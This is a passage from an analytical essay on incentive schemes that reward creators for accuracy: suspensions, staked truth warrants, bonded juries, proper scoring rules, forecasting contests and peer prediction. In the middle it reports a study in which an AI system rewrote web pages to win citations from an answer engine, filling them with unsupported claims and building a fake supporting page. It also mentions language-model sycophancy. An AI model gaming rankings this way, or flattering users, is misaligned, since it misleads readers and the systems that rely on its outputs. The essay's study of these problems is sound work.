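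Suspension takes away future income, so it can work like a large reserve that nobody has to deposit. The man in Pakistan who made around $1,500 a month from his Facebook page would lose about $4,500 in a 90-day suspension like the one X uses for undisclosed war videos. With that loss, the platform would need to catch only about one fabricated post in 180.

This works only if he can't come back under another name. Suppose a replacement account costs $50, including the trouble of building an audience. Then no suspension can cost him more than $50, and the platform has to catch a third of his false posts. Online marketplaces already have this problem. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) mentions sellers who used several fake accounts to cheat customers and the platform out of about a million dollars. Amazon and Taobao, the Chinese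 shopping site, require company registration partly to make it harder for banned sellers to return.

Platforms tend to protect themselves from new accounts with audience thresholds, but these do little to stop fabricators. X requires 500,000 impressions in 90 days, which five posts of 100,000 impressions each would meet. Reaching that threshold costs an accurate writer $200 and a fabricator 50 cents.

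Building the reserve from a new creator's first payments doesn't work either. Suppose the platform holds back the first nine payments of $25, for a total of $225, audits a tenth of posts and keeps everything if one fails. A fabricator has a 39% chance of getting all nine posts past the audits, so they collect $87 on average after spending 90 cents, and the only other money they risk is what they earned by fabricating. A platform would do better to ask for a deposit before the first payment, audit every early post, or check identity strictly enough that a banned person cannot easily return.

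### Asking creators to stake their own money

An author can back a particular claim with a deposit, an arrangement that Van Alstyne, a professor at Boston University, calls a truth warrant. A third party holds the money in escrow for a set time. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can pay a modest fee to challenge it, and a random sample of other users decides. If they find the claim false, the challenger takes the deposit. If they find it true, or if nobody challenges it, the author gets the deposit back.

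The penalty for a false claim should match the harm the claim is expected to do. Nobody knows that figure in advance, so Van Alstyne would raise the penalty each time the same author lied, until the lying stopped. Warrants are voluntary, and he expects readers to distrust strong claims whose authors won't back them with one.

For half-truths, he proposes returning half the money. His example is an advert saying that Joe Biden tried to get a Ukrainian prosecutor fired while his son sat on the board of a corrupt Ukrainian company. Each fact is roughly right, but the advert implies that Biden was protecting the company, when he wanted the prosecutor removed for failing to pursue corruption. Returning half the money weakens deterrence. Even if the platform cancelled the whole payment, a $225 stake would make half-truths unprofitable only if the platform caught at least 18% of them.

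A warrant replaces random audits with challengers, so q depends on whether someone finds it worthwhile to object. In the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), the rules tell AI sellers that a warrant is at risk only if a buyer challenges it. The challenge fee therefore matters a great deal. *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024), a similar proposal by two law professors, suggests a single-digit percentage of the stake with a minimum, according to *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026). On a $225 stake, a 5% fee is $11.25. If preparing a challenge also takes an hour worth $20, the total cost is $31.25, and a challenge is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is at least 14%.

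Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, ask much more of challengers. Their proposal, from the consultancy PwC Australia and the University of New South Wales, works like this:

1. The creator posts a bond, β, on a factual claim.
2. A challenger puts up a bond of the same size and submits evidence. If several people want to challenge, the system takes them one at a time in random order.
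3. An odd-numbered jury votes. Each juror also posts a small bond, which they lose if they don't vote or if other users rate their written reasoning as poor.
4. The loser's bond goes to the winner (π_c), the jurors (π_j each) and the system's running costs (π_p), so that π_c + Σπ_j + π_p = β.

Losers pay for the whole system, and the equal bonds discourage many good challenges as well as frivolous ones. If jurors and running costs take 30% of a $225 bond, a successful challenger gains $157.50 and an unsuccessful one loses $225. Allowing the same $20 for preparation, a challenge is profitable on average only if the challenger is at least 64% sure of winning, so a reader with a strong suspicion but no proof would not file one.

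Barbosa and colleagues accept that an unchallenged claim isn't necessarily true. It may be too dull for anyone to bother challenging, or the people who could disprove it may not have seen it. Random audits don't have this weakness, so a platform that uses challenges still needs some audits.

### What happened when people could vouch for headlines

The largest tests of warrants are three preregistered experiments with 5,277 people, reported in *Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025), a Boston University dissertation. In the first, 1,490 social media users decided whether to share each of 20 headlines. They earned five cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost five for a boring one, whether or not it was true, which imitates engagement pay. Some could also warrant a headline as true, earning ten cents if it was and losing ten if it wasn't. Others could declare a headline true without gaining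 or losing money. The third experiment repeated the sharing task with 1,784 people and added a group who received nothing for sharing.

| What participants could earn | True headlines shared per false one, experiment 1 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for sharing | – | 1.31 |
| Pay for interesting headlines | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus a free declaration of truth | 1.00 | – |
| The same, plus a warrant worth ten cents either way | 1.64 | 1.48 |

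Warrants more than doubled the ratio of true to false headlines compared with engagement pay alone. They also affected posts that carried no warrant. Out of five interesting false headlines, people with paid warrants shared 1.40 on average without vouching for them, compared with 1.95 for people with free declarations, although both groups earned the same for such posts.

People with engagement pay and warrants shared true headlines 27 percentage points more often than unpaid people did, but they also shared false ones 16 points more often. Warrants therefore undid only part of the damage from engagement pay.

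Warrants also affect readers. In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. A paid warrant raised ratings by 0.36 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, so a liar willing to risk the stake would gain some credibility. In the third experiment, where readers had already used the system, warrants no longer made false headlines more believable.

Nichols's design left out the hardest parts of a real system. It used bonuses in place of the escrow and the challenges, so every warrant received an immediate, correct verdict, as if q were 100% and judges never made mistakes. Participants passed on other people's headlines and could not invent their own. They also earned ten cents for vouching correctly, whereas Van Alstyne's honest author only gets the stake back. The results therefore support a combination of reward and penalty better than they support a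 stake alone.

The 2025 marketplace study tested warrants with 250 people over 5,208 rounds of buying and selling. A warrant increased sales by nearly twice as much as a good reputation score did, and it shortened the wait for a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment. That is promising for new creators, who have no track record. But unlike buyers, who soon find out whether a product is any good, readers of a false story may never learn that it was false.

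### Wealth, juries and chilled speech

Stakes favour people with money. A careful writer who puts $225 behind each of four posts a day, with a two-week challenge period, would have $9,000 tied up at any time. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, yet they also suggest showing posts with larger bonds to more people. They argue that creators wouldn't be buying attention, because they could lose the bond and larger bonds would attract more challengers. That argument depends on challengers catching false posts. Until one succeeds, a rich liar gets more reach than an honest writer who can't afford the bond.

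A single reserve for the whole account is cheaper for honest people, but the platform also has to cancel the full payment if any post fails a check. Otherwise a fabricator could publish 40 false posts at once, lose the $225 reserve and the payments for the four or so that reviewers caught, and still make about $674. With full cancellation, the fabricator would lose about $211 on average.

Requiring a stake on every post does have the advantage of costing mass producers the most. Someone publishing 300 fabricated posts a day would need $67,500 a day in stakes. Margolin and Wang make a related proposal aimed at this kind of mass posting in *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media*. Users would have to declare that they want a message to be able to spread, and accept some liability for any harm if it does.

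Shared prejudice among jurors is more worrying than conspiracy because it can affect many more people. Barbosa and colleagues calculate that if 10% of potential jurors secretly coordinated their votes, they would control a 21-person jury less than 0.2% of the time. But if 40% of the pool would vote against a true claim because they dislike it, a 21-person jury would reject it about 17% of the time. At 55%, the jury would reject it about two times in three, and a bigger jury would reject it even more often.

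A jury's prejudices would also influence what creators write. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) paid social media users if recipients judged their messages truthful. The payment made the messages less truthful, because senders gave recipients false information that suited the recipients' politics.

Van Alstyne replies that no method of judging truth avoids errors and hard cases, so critics should compare a jury's mistakes with those of platforms' current moderation. He expects partisans to accept a procedure in advance, not to agree with its verdicts. One body would define what counts as false, randomly chosen jurors would apply the definition, and the platform would carry out the decision. Nichols cites research in which juries of ordinary people were about as accurate as experts. Harper and Bambauer doubt that the public would see any of this as neutral, and expect many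 people to regard it as another elite project to define fake news. They also note that retired judges would be more credible than jurors but expensive.

Stakes could also discourage honest people from speaking. Van Alstyne answers that they are voluntary, which he thinks would also help them survive a First Amendment challenge. But if readers take a missing warrant as a sign of lying, as he hopes, people who can't afford one don't have an entirely free choice. Harper and Bambauer add that news changes by the hour, so it's unclear which version of a story a journalist would be vouching for, and that newsrooms with shrinking revenue won't welcome more risk. In Nichols's first experiment, the option to warrant increased sharing by 8 percentage points, but participants were risking only ten cents. A platform could reduce the chilling effect by letting creators keep their stake if they correct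 a post before anyone challenges it.

### Why a penalty alone stalls

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) directly compared penalties and rewards in simulations of AI search engines that answer questions and cite web pages. Website owners want citations because they bring traffic. An AI system rewrote their pages over five rounds to win more citations, while an answer engine tried to resist. When the engine had only a standard defence, the rewritten pages gradually filled with unsupported claims.

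The paper's mathematics suggests why penalties weaken. Let α be the strength of the penalty for pages that look manipulated. The best strength for the engine is:

α* = max{0, (B − μβρσ₁σ₂) / (Q + γ)}

B measures how much visibility the penalty takes from manipulated pages. The term μβρσ₁σ₂ is the loss from punishing good pages by mistake, and it grows with ρ, the correlation between a page's real quality and its signs of manipulation. Q and γ limit how quickly a stronger penalty is worth adopting. As good and manipulated pages become more alike, the best penalty gets weaker, until the engine is better off without one. The same could happen on a social platform if fabricated posts looked as polished and confident as careful reporting.

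Xu and colleagues' solution is to have the engine compare the original page with the rewrite and give credit, up to a limit, for facts that the original supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. A rewrite of a page about earphones would get credit for highlighting the battery life and weight, but not for adding "industry-leading". The engine subtracts the credit from the page's suspicion score and ranks the least suspicious pages first.

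The next table gives the results, in percentage points, for shopping questions with one of the three AI models tested. The second column is the share of the visibility gain from rewriting that the defence removed. The third is the change in the owners' visibility compared with before any rewriting.

| Defence | Rewriting gains removed | Owners' visibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the engine about suspicious pages | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
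| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Penalty plus reward for verifiable facts | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Removing suspicious pages stopped manipulation, but the owners lost almost as many points as the defence gained. The reward without the penalty also failed, with a negative sum, because owners collected the credit and kept manipulating. Combining the reward with the penalty produced the highest sum for all three models on all three sets of questions, beating the next best defence by an average of 12.1 points. The combination still worked, though less well, when the rewriting system knew the rule.

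The sum is the paper's own measure, and it gives equal weight to stopping manipulation and protecting owners' visibility. The owners were AI systems competing for citations, so the results are only suggestive for people competing for money. Still, they support the arithmetic of the running example, in which a $225 penalty stopped fabrication but made accurate posts lose $15. A reward for confirmed facts also discourages creators from writing vaguely, since a vague post contains nothing to confirm.

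The evidence a platform accepts as confirmation matters as much as the size of the reward. Xu and colleagues considered rewarding signs of authority, such as attributions to experts, but found that most could not be verified, so the reward would have encouraged invented sources. In another test, the rewriting system also created a separate web page to support its made-up claims, and the engine missed many of the false claims when it checked against that page. Checking against the original page was safer, but it only shows that the rewrite matches that page, which may itself be wrong. Reviewers auditing a creator's post would need records that the creator did not write, such as a court file or a parliament's voting list.

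## Score claims that events will settle

A claim like "The minister will resign before Friday" needs no reviewer, because the answer will be public by Saturday. But an honest creator can't be sure of it when posting. Someone with good sources might put the chance at 60%. If the platform pays for being right and fines for being wrong, this person has to either keep quiet or present a guess as a fact. The platform could instead ask for the probability and pay according to how close it is to the outcome.

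A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if people earn at least as much on average by stating the probability they believe as by stating any other, and strictly proper if they earn more.

### A rule that rewards the honest number

The best-known scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described US Weather Bureau forecasters who were tempted to forecast whatever would get a good mark instead of what they expected. He proposed asking for probabilities and adding up the squared differences between those and the outcomes, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who claimed certainty without the skill to justify it would be "fooling nobody but himself". In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19. Giving a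 30% chance every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42.

Turned round so that a higher score is better, this is the quadratic rule:

score = 1 − (x − r)²

Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the probability the creator reports. If the creator believes the probability is p, the average score they expect is:

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

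Only the last term depends on the report, r. It is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise, so a creator expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. A creator who believes 60% expects 0.76 by saying 60%. Saying 90% lowers that by the square of the exaggeration, 0.3² = 0.09, to 0.67.

Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the creator gave to whatever happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to I. J. Good in 1952. Paying the probability itself, without the logarithm, is simpler but isn't proper. The table shows the payment that a creator who believes an event is 60% likely expects from each rule.

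| Reported probability | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Probability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.76 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.74 | −0.73 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.67 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.60 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

In the last column, the creator does best by claiming to be certain. By contrast, under the logarithmic rule, anyone who says 100% and is wrong owes an infinite amount, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns users of its forecasting site, and no reserve can cover that. Quadratic scores stay between 0 and 1, so they are easier to turn into money.

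Leonard Savage showed in 1971 how to build every proper rule. Draw a curve G(p) for the average score of an honest person who believes p. The curve has to bend upwards, like a bowl, and the rule then pays:

- G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens
- G(r) − rG′(r) if it doesn't

G′ is the slope of the curve. If the creator's report stays fixed, their average score changes with their belief along a straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability and lies below it elsewhere. A dishonest report therefore earns a lower average score than an honest one. For the quadratic rule, G(p) is 1 − p + p². A designer can choose the curve first to set how much more a confident creator should earn than an unsure one. Some prediction markets use the same construction to set their prices.

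### Multiplying the score by views brings the exaggeration back

Multiplying scores by views, which platforms would naturally want to do to pay more for accurate posts that many people see, can reward exaggeration. Suppose the creator who believes an event is 60% likely gets 10,000 views with an honest post and 20,000 with one that says 90%. The honest post earns 10,000 × 0.76 = 7,600 points on average, and the exaggerated one earns 20,000 × 0.67 = 13,400. Exaggerating lowers the creator's average score by 12% when views don't count but raises it by 76% when they do.

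This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let N(r) be the views a post gets when it reports r, so that the creator expects:

N(r) × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

Start from the honest report and raise it very slightly. The squared term barely moves, because the square of a tiny number is far tinier, but the views change at the rate N′(p). Pay therefore changes at the rate:

N′(p) × [1 − p(1 − p)]

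The bracket is never less than 0.75, so the creator gains by overstating if confidence attracts views and by understating if caution does. Honesty is best only when N′(p) is zero. Creators can hold any belief, so this has to be true for every p, which means that views can't depend on the report at all. Even a mild dependence can distort reports a lot. If each extra percentage point of confidence brings 1% more views, a creator who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting about 93%.

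Views that depend on the outcome are also a problem. A post predicting the minister's resignation may go viral if the minister resigns. If that doubles its views, a creator who thinks the resignation is 60% likely does best by saying 75%. The platform can avoid this by counting only the views from before the event. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, found the same flaw in a different payment rule, which divides each person's score by everybody's total. The total depends on the outcome, so forecasters have a reason to report probabilities they don't believe.

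It is safer for a platform to decide what each question is worth before anyone posts about it than to weight the score by the creator's average views over the previous three months. Today's report can't change that average, but exaggerating today raises the average used three months later.

The platform might also keep engagement pay and add the score as a separate payment, which works better than multiplying the two. At the running example's $0.25 per 1,000 views, the honest post earns $2.50 from views and the exaggerated one $5. If views rise steadily with the stated probability and the platform pays $125 times the score, the creator does best by saying 63%, an exaggeration readers would hardly notice. For posts with ten times as many views, the best answer rises to 93%, so the payment for the score has to be large compared with the payment for views.

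*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives a payment rule that exactly offsets this kind of conflict. Its example is a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in the park, and who is related to the owner of an indoor venue. An ordinary proper scoring rule fails because the forecaster gains from a forecast of rain. Boutilier's rule pays the proper score minus that private gain, so the forecaster's total is the proper score. A platform can subtract its own engagement pay because it knows the amount, which in effect means not paying for views on scored posts. It can't do the same for sponsorships and new followers, because it doesn't know what they are worth to the creator. For cases where the decision maker knows the private gain only roughly, Boutilier proves limits on how far the forecaster will stray from an honest forecast.

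### Paying for research

A proper rule encourages creators to report honestly what they know, but someone who knows nothing can also report honestly and get paid. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens. At $125 times the score, a person who posted "50%" under 300 questions a day would collect $28,125 a day without reading any of them.

So the platform should pay only for the gain from research. A creator whose research takes them from 50% to 90% sure raises their expected score from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. If the research costs $20, the platform has to subtract the 0.75 that an uninformed person would get and multiply the rest by at least $20 / 0.16 = $125 a claim. The next table shows what $125 × (score − 0.75) pays.

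| Creator | If right | If wrong | Average payment | After research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $20, becomes 90% sure, says 90% | $30 | −$70 | $20 | $0 |
| Knows nothing, says 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Knows nothing, says 90% | $30 | −$70 | −$20 | −$20 |

The scale would have to be $250 to cover the full $40 cost of the accurate post in the running example. The negative payments could come from the previous section's $225 reserve, which would cover three wrong answers at the $125 scale.

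The payment rule should subtract the score of a forecast anyone could get for free, which is often not 50%. If every newspaper already expects the minister to resign, a creator can copy the consensus of 95% and earn $25 on average without adding any information. Metaculus found that a bot copying the other users' combined forecast would have come first in one of its early tournaments and won about 15% of the prize money. It responded by hiding that forecast for a period.

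AI forecasts are another free source of answers. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in a field of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, although it placed only 33rd of 54 among those who had answered most of the questions. A platform could run a bot like this on every question and subtract its score. If the free forecast is b and the creator honestly believes p, the average payment is then:

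scale × (p − b)²

A creator who copies the bot's forecast earns nothing, and neither does an honest one who only confirms it. As bots improve, creators will have less to add and so will earn less. If the bot's forecast is 80% and research brings the creator to 90%, the payment at a scale of $125 is $1.25. Covering $20 of research would take a scale of $2,000.

Subtracting a free forecast's score leaves the rule proper because the creator's report can't change that score, but dividing by it usually makes the rule improper. Weather forecasters often use "skill scores", which divide the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper.

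A different scoring rule can pay for research more cheaply than the quadratic rule. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) finds the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. That rule's curve G is V-shaped, with its point at the forecast a creator could make without research. If that forecast is 50%, the rule pays 1 when the creator names the right side and 0 when they name the wrong one. Moving from 50% to 90% raises the expected score by 0.4, compared with 0.16 under the quadratic rule, so a scale of $50 is enough. After subtracting the uninformed score of 0.5, the creator gets $25 for being right and loses $25 for being wrong, rather than the $70 above.

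The difference is even larger when research yields less. If $20 of work moves a creator's forecast only from 50% to 60%, the quadratic rule needs a scale of $2,000 and the V-shaped rule needs $200. But the V-shaped rule pays the same for "60%" as for "90%", so creators have no reason to tell readers which they mean. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a very small amount of a strictly proper rule gives them one at almost no cost. The V-shaped rule also requires the designer to know the free forecast. Li and colleagues prove that when the designer doesn't know it, no rule can do better than the quadratic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

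When a post makes several claims, letting the creator choose which one is scored can reward research more than averaging the scores. Suppose a post makes ten claims, an uninformed creator would give each a 50% chance of being true, and $20 of research has a one in ten chance of settling each. If the platform averages ten V-shaped scores, the research raises the expected score by 0.05, so the platform must pay $400 per point to cover the creator's work. If the creator may choose the scored claim after doing the research, the expected gain is about 0.33, and about $61 per point is enough.

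These calculations assume that creators care only about the average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example of what happens when they don't. An analyst paid 100 times the quadratic score believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way. Someone who dislikes risk enough will report 50%, so cautious creators would publish too many forecasts near 50%.

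Liu and Saona prove that, among people with a standard form of risk aversion, only the simplest rules keep everyone honest however cautious they are. Apart from special payments for claims of certainty, such a rule can only pay a fixed higher sum when the outcome the creator called more likely happens and a fixed lower sum when it doesn't. The V-shaped rule with a free forecast of 50% is of this kind. But it doesn't help with a cautious creator who would rather not be scored.

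Paying creators in lottery tickets also gets around risk aversion. A score of 0.76 would give the creator a 76% chance of a fixed prize, and anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it, however risk-averse they are.

Research also tends to come in small steps, with the creator deciding after each phone call whether to make another. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2021), which forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), models this as an expert who can pay to flip a biased coin as often as they like before predicting how it will land. Every proper rule makes honest reporting the expert's best choice, but some rules make more flips worthwhile than others, and the paper finds the one that leaves the smallest error.

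### Why a prize for the best forecaster rewards bluffing

Witkowski and colleagues write that most real forecasting schemes are contests, partly because paying every creator a small score takes many transactions and one big prize attracts more attention. But when the prize goes to the best score, honest forecasts no longer reliably earn the most, even if the score itself is proper.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three people forecasting an event with a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob has the best score if the event happens, and Charlie has the best score if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though she is by far the best forecaster. If she says 0% or 100% instead, she wins half the time.

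Contestants do behave like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he told Kaggle he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

No contest that always picks the winner by a fixed formula can make honesty strictly best, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. Their repair is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters, each person's chance of the prize is:

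1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The chances always add up to 1, and nobody's report affects the score theirs is compared with. An honest report therefore gives the highest average score and the highest chance of winning. With the quadratic rule, Alice's chance in the example above rises from 0 to 39%, while Bob and Charlie have 31% each on average. If Alice falsely reported 90%, her chance would fall to 33%.

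A lottery on a single event leaves a lot to luck, so the design holds one for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Skill still takes many events to show. Frongillo and colleagues calculate that, by the original proof, reliably finding a nearly best forecaster among 100 would take around a million events. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events needed grows in line with n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, rather than the n² log n in the original proof. They also offer a different lottery that needs far fewer events. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy in that lottery, but any report more than a small distance from the truth is sure to reduce the forecaster's chances.

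A social platform can avoid this problem by paying every creator their score. But giving the top 2% of scorers an "accurate creator" badge or extra reach would recreate it.

### What forecasting sites pay

Forecasting sites have used these rules for years, although hardly any pay people directly according to a proper score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued that Good Judgment Open's rule was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities and withhold information to improve their chance of a top place.

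Metaculus has since changed its rules. Its previous system paid out more than $50,000 over three years, but in some tournaments one person won over 90% of the money, according to Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores*. Winnings are now proportional to the square of each person's total score relative to other forecasters. Metaculus also considered exponentials. According to *New Tournament Scoring*, one version would give all the money to a single user if there were enough questions, while another would give everyone only a little.

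Squaring still rewards some bluffing. A forecaster whose total is sure to be 10 gets a weight of 100, while one with an even chance of totaling 0 or 20 gets 200 on average. The effect is weaker in tournaments with hundreds of questions, because any one bluff changes the total only slightly.

The largest regular payments now go to people who build forecasting bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers $175,000 a year, including a $50,000 tournament every four months and a $1,000 one every two weeks. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots forecast 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, and that 111 of them came from outside Metaculus. If those 111 had shared the $50,000 equally, each would have earned about $1.52 a question. That could cover the cost of running a bot, but it would buy less than five minutes of a human creator's time at $20 an hour. The $50,000 would also pay for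 2,500 claims at $20 of research each.

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, and the 2026 edition has a $10,000 prize pool. Only forecasts standing on 17 January count towards the prizes, so nobody can win by using later news. A platform that scored posts should likewise lock the probability at the moment of posting, and should subtract the score of the free forecast from that same moment. Otherwise late posters would profit from news that was already public.

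The payments most like a creator's came from a policy forecasting challenge that the research institute RAND ran with Metaculus. The challenge scored forecasts and also gave university students prizes for written comments explaining what would drive an outcome and how this should change the forecast. Six people won a total of $3,800 for 24 comments, at $200 a comment and up to $1,600 per person. Explanations can't be scored like forecasts, so these prizes depended on somebody's judgment of the writing.

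### Few posts make a claim that can be scored

A scoring rule needs a claim with a date, a source that will settle it and a probability. Professionals write tournament questions to include all three. Two from the spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

Creators rarely make claims that future events will settle. Tutorials, jokes, reviews and commentary contain none, and the false stories from the Sri Lankan and YouTube networks described earlier were about things that had supposedly already happened, such as Keir Starmer's resignation or the destruction of Mykolaiv. If a careful news writer publishes 40 posts a fortnight, loses $15 on each under engagement pay, and makes a dated forecast in one of them, the score would earn the writer about $20 against a loss of $600.

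The platform can't solve this by inviting creators to write their own questions. A creator could predict that they will wear a red hat in Tuesday's video, report 100% and then wear it. If the free forecast was 50%, that would earn $31.25 at a scale of $125, as often as the creator liked. The theory assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 statement of this assumption. A creator with millions of followers may break it without trying, for example by predicting that a small bank will run out of cash.

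The platform, or someone it trusts, therefore has to write the questions and let creators attach a probability to them. This needn't cost much. Metaculus already writes and settles the questions in its fortnightly series automatically, about 60 at a time, and accepts slightly noisier results in return. Questions about a company's deliveries or a minister's job could be handled this way. There probably wouldn't be a question that matched a local reporter's story about the town council.

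Scoring can cover more claims if a reviewer's verdict takes the place of the event. The creator states how sure they are that the minister voted against the bill, and x is 1 if an audit confirms it. With one post in ten audited, the platform multiplies the payment by ten, so an audited claim made at 90% confidence earns $300 if correct and loses $700 if wrong. If high-earning posts are audited more often, as recommended in the previous section, the platform has to divide each payment by that post's audit rate. Otherwise the score would count more often for a bolder claim that drew more views, and creators would again profit from exaggerating. There may be no event or record that gives x a value for the claim that the minister's reforms lengthened hospital waiting lists.

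## Pay for agreement between peers when nothing settles the claim

For claims like the one about waiting lists, a platform can pay people to read the posts and judge each one true or false, then base creators' pay on their verdicts. But these judges need a reason to actually read the posts, because nobody can check their answers.

When nothing settles whether a post is true, peer prediction pays each judge according to how their answers relate to other judges' answers. Suppose half the posts are true, a judge who reads a post properly is right 80% of the time, and judges make their mistakes independently. Two such judges agree on 68% of posts, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). So a judge who thinks a post is true expects a 68% chance that another judge thinks so too.

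### Turning an answer into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original rule in 2005. It treats a judge's answer as a forecast of somebody else's answer:

1. The platform works out beforehand how judges' answers are related.
2. When a judge calls a post true, the platform converts this into a 68% forecast that a randomly chosen second judge will also call it true. If the judge says "false", the forecast is 32%.
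3. The platform scores the forecast against the second judge's actual answer, using a proper scoring rule.

If the other judge is honest, a judge who thinks a post is true expects to earn 0.78 for saying so and 0.65 for lying under the quadratic rule from the previous section. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everybody says "true" without reading anything, each judge earns 0.90, which is more than honest judges earn. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the 2005 rule, and adds that the rule works only if what one judge sees carries some information about what the other will see.

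A platform would also have to know the 68% in advance, and it rarely would. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how it could instead ask the judges themselves or compare their answers across many posts.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks the judges. Each one gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the other judges will say "true" and "false". Part of the payment rewards an accurate prediction. The rest rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted:

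score for a verdict = log(actual share giving it / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose the post is true, so 80% of judges call it true. Those judges predicted that 68% would call it true, and the other 20% predicted 32%, so the geometric mean is 58.5%. "True" therefore scores log(0.80/0.585) = 0.31. "False" was chosen by 20% of judges, compared with a predicted 37.2%, so it scores log(0.20/0.372) = −0.62. The judges who got it right earn more, although the platform never learns whether the post is true.

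*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits Prelec with the first rule that needs no advance knowledge of how answers are related. His guarantee requires an unlimited number of judges, but others have since produced versions for small groups. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues doubt that platforms will adopt any of these rules, because asking for predictions makes the form clumsy and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

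*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies Prelec's rule to language models, for which a clumsy form is not a problem. It uses the rule as a training reward to stop models from telling users what they want to hear, and proves that a model gets the highest reward by predicting the other responses honestly, even in a group of two.

### Subtracting the agreement that laziness produces

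Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a simpler solution in 2013, which uses each judge's answers to several posts. The platform picks one post that both judges have rated, and two further posts, one rated by each judge. Each judge then earns:

(1 if they agree on the shared post, otherwise 0) − (1 if their answers to the two different posts match, otherwise 0)

The subtracted part measures how often the judges would agree if they were looking at different posts. Two judges who always say "true" agree on every post they share, but they also match on every unrelated post, so the difference is zero.

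| What the two judges do | Agree on the same post | Agree on different posts | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "true" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, one always says "true" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both paste the same AI verdict | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we leave out the last row, this is a real improvement on the 2005 rule. The judges would do equally well if they all swapped "true" and "false" throughout, but they have no reason to do so.

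If judging a post takes six minutes, worth $2 at $20 an hour, the platform has to pay at least $2 / 0.18 = $11.11 per point. But the payment varies widely from post to post. An honest judge gains $11.11 on 34% of posts, loses $11.11 on 16% and gets nothing on the other half. As with the Kenyan writers, those who dislike risk are the most likely to give up.

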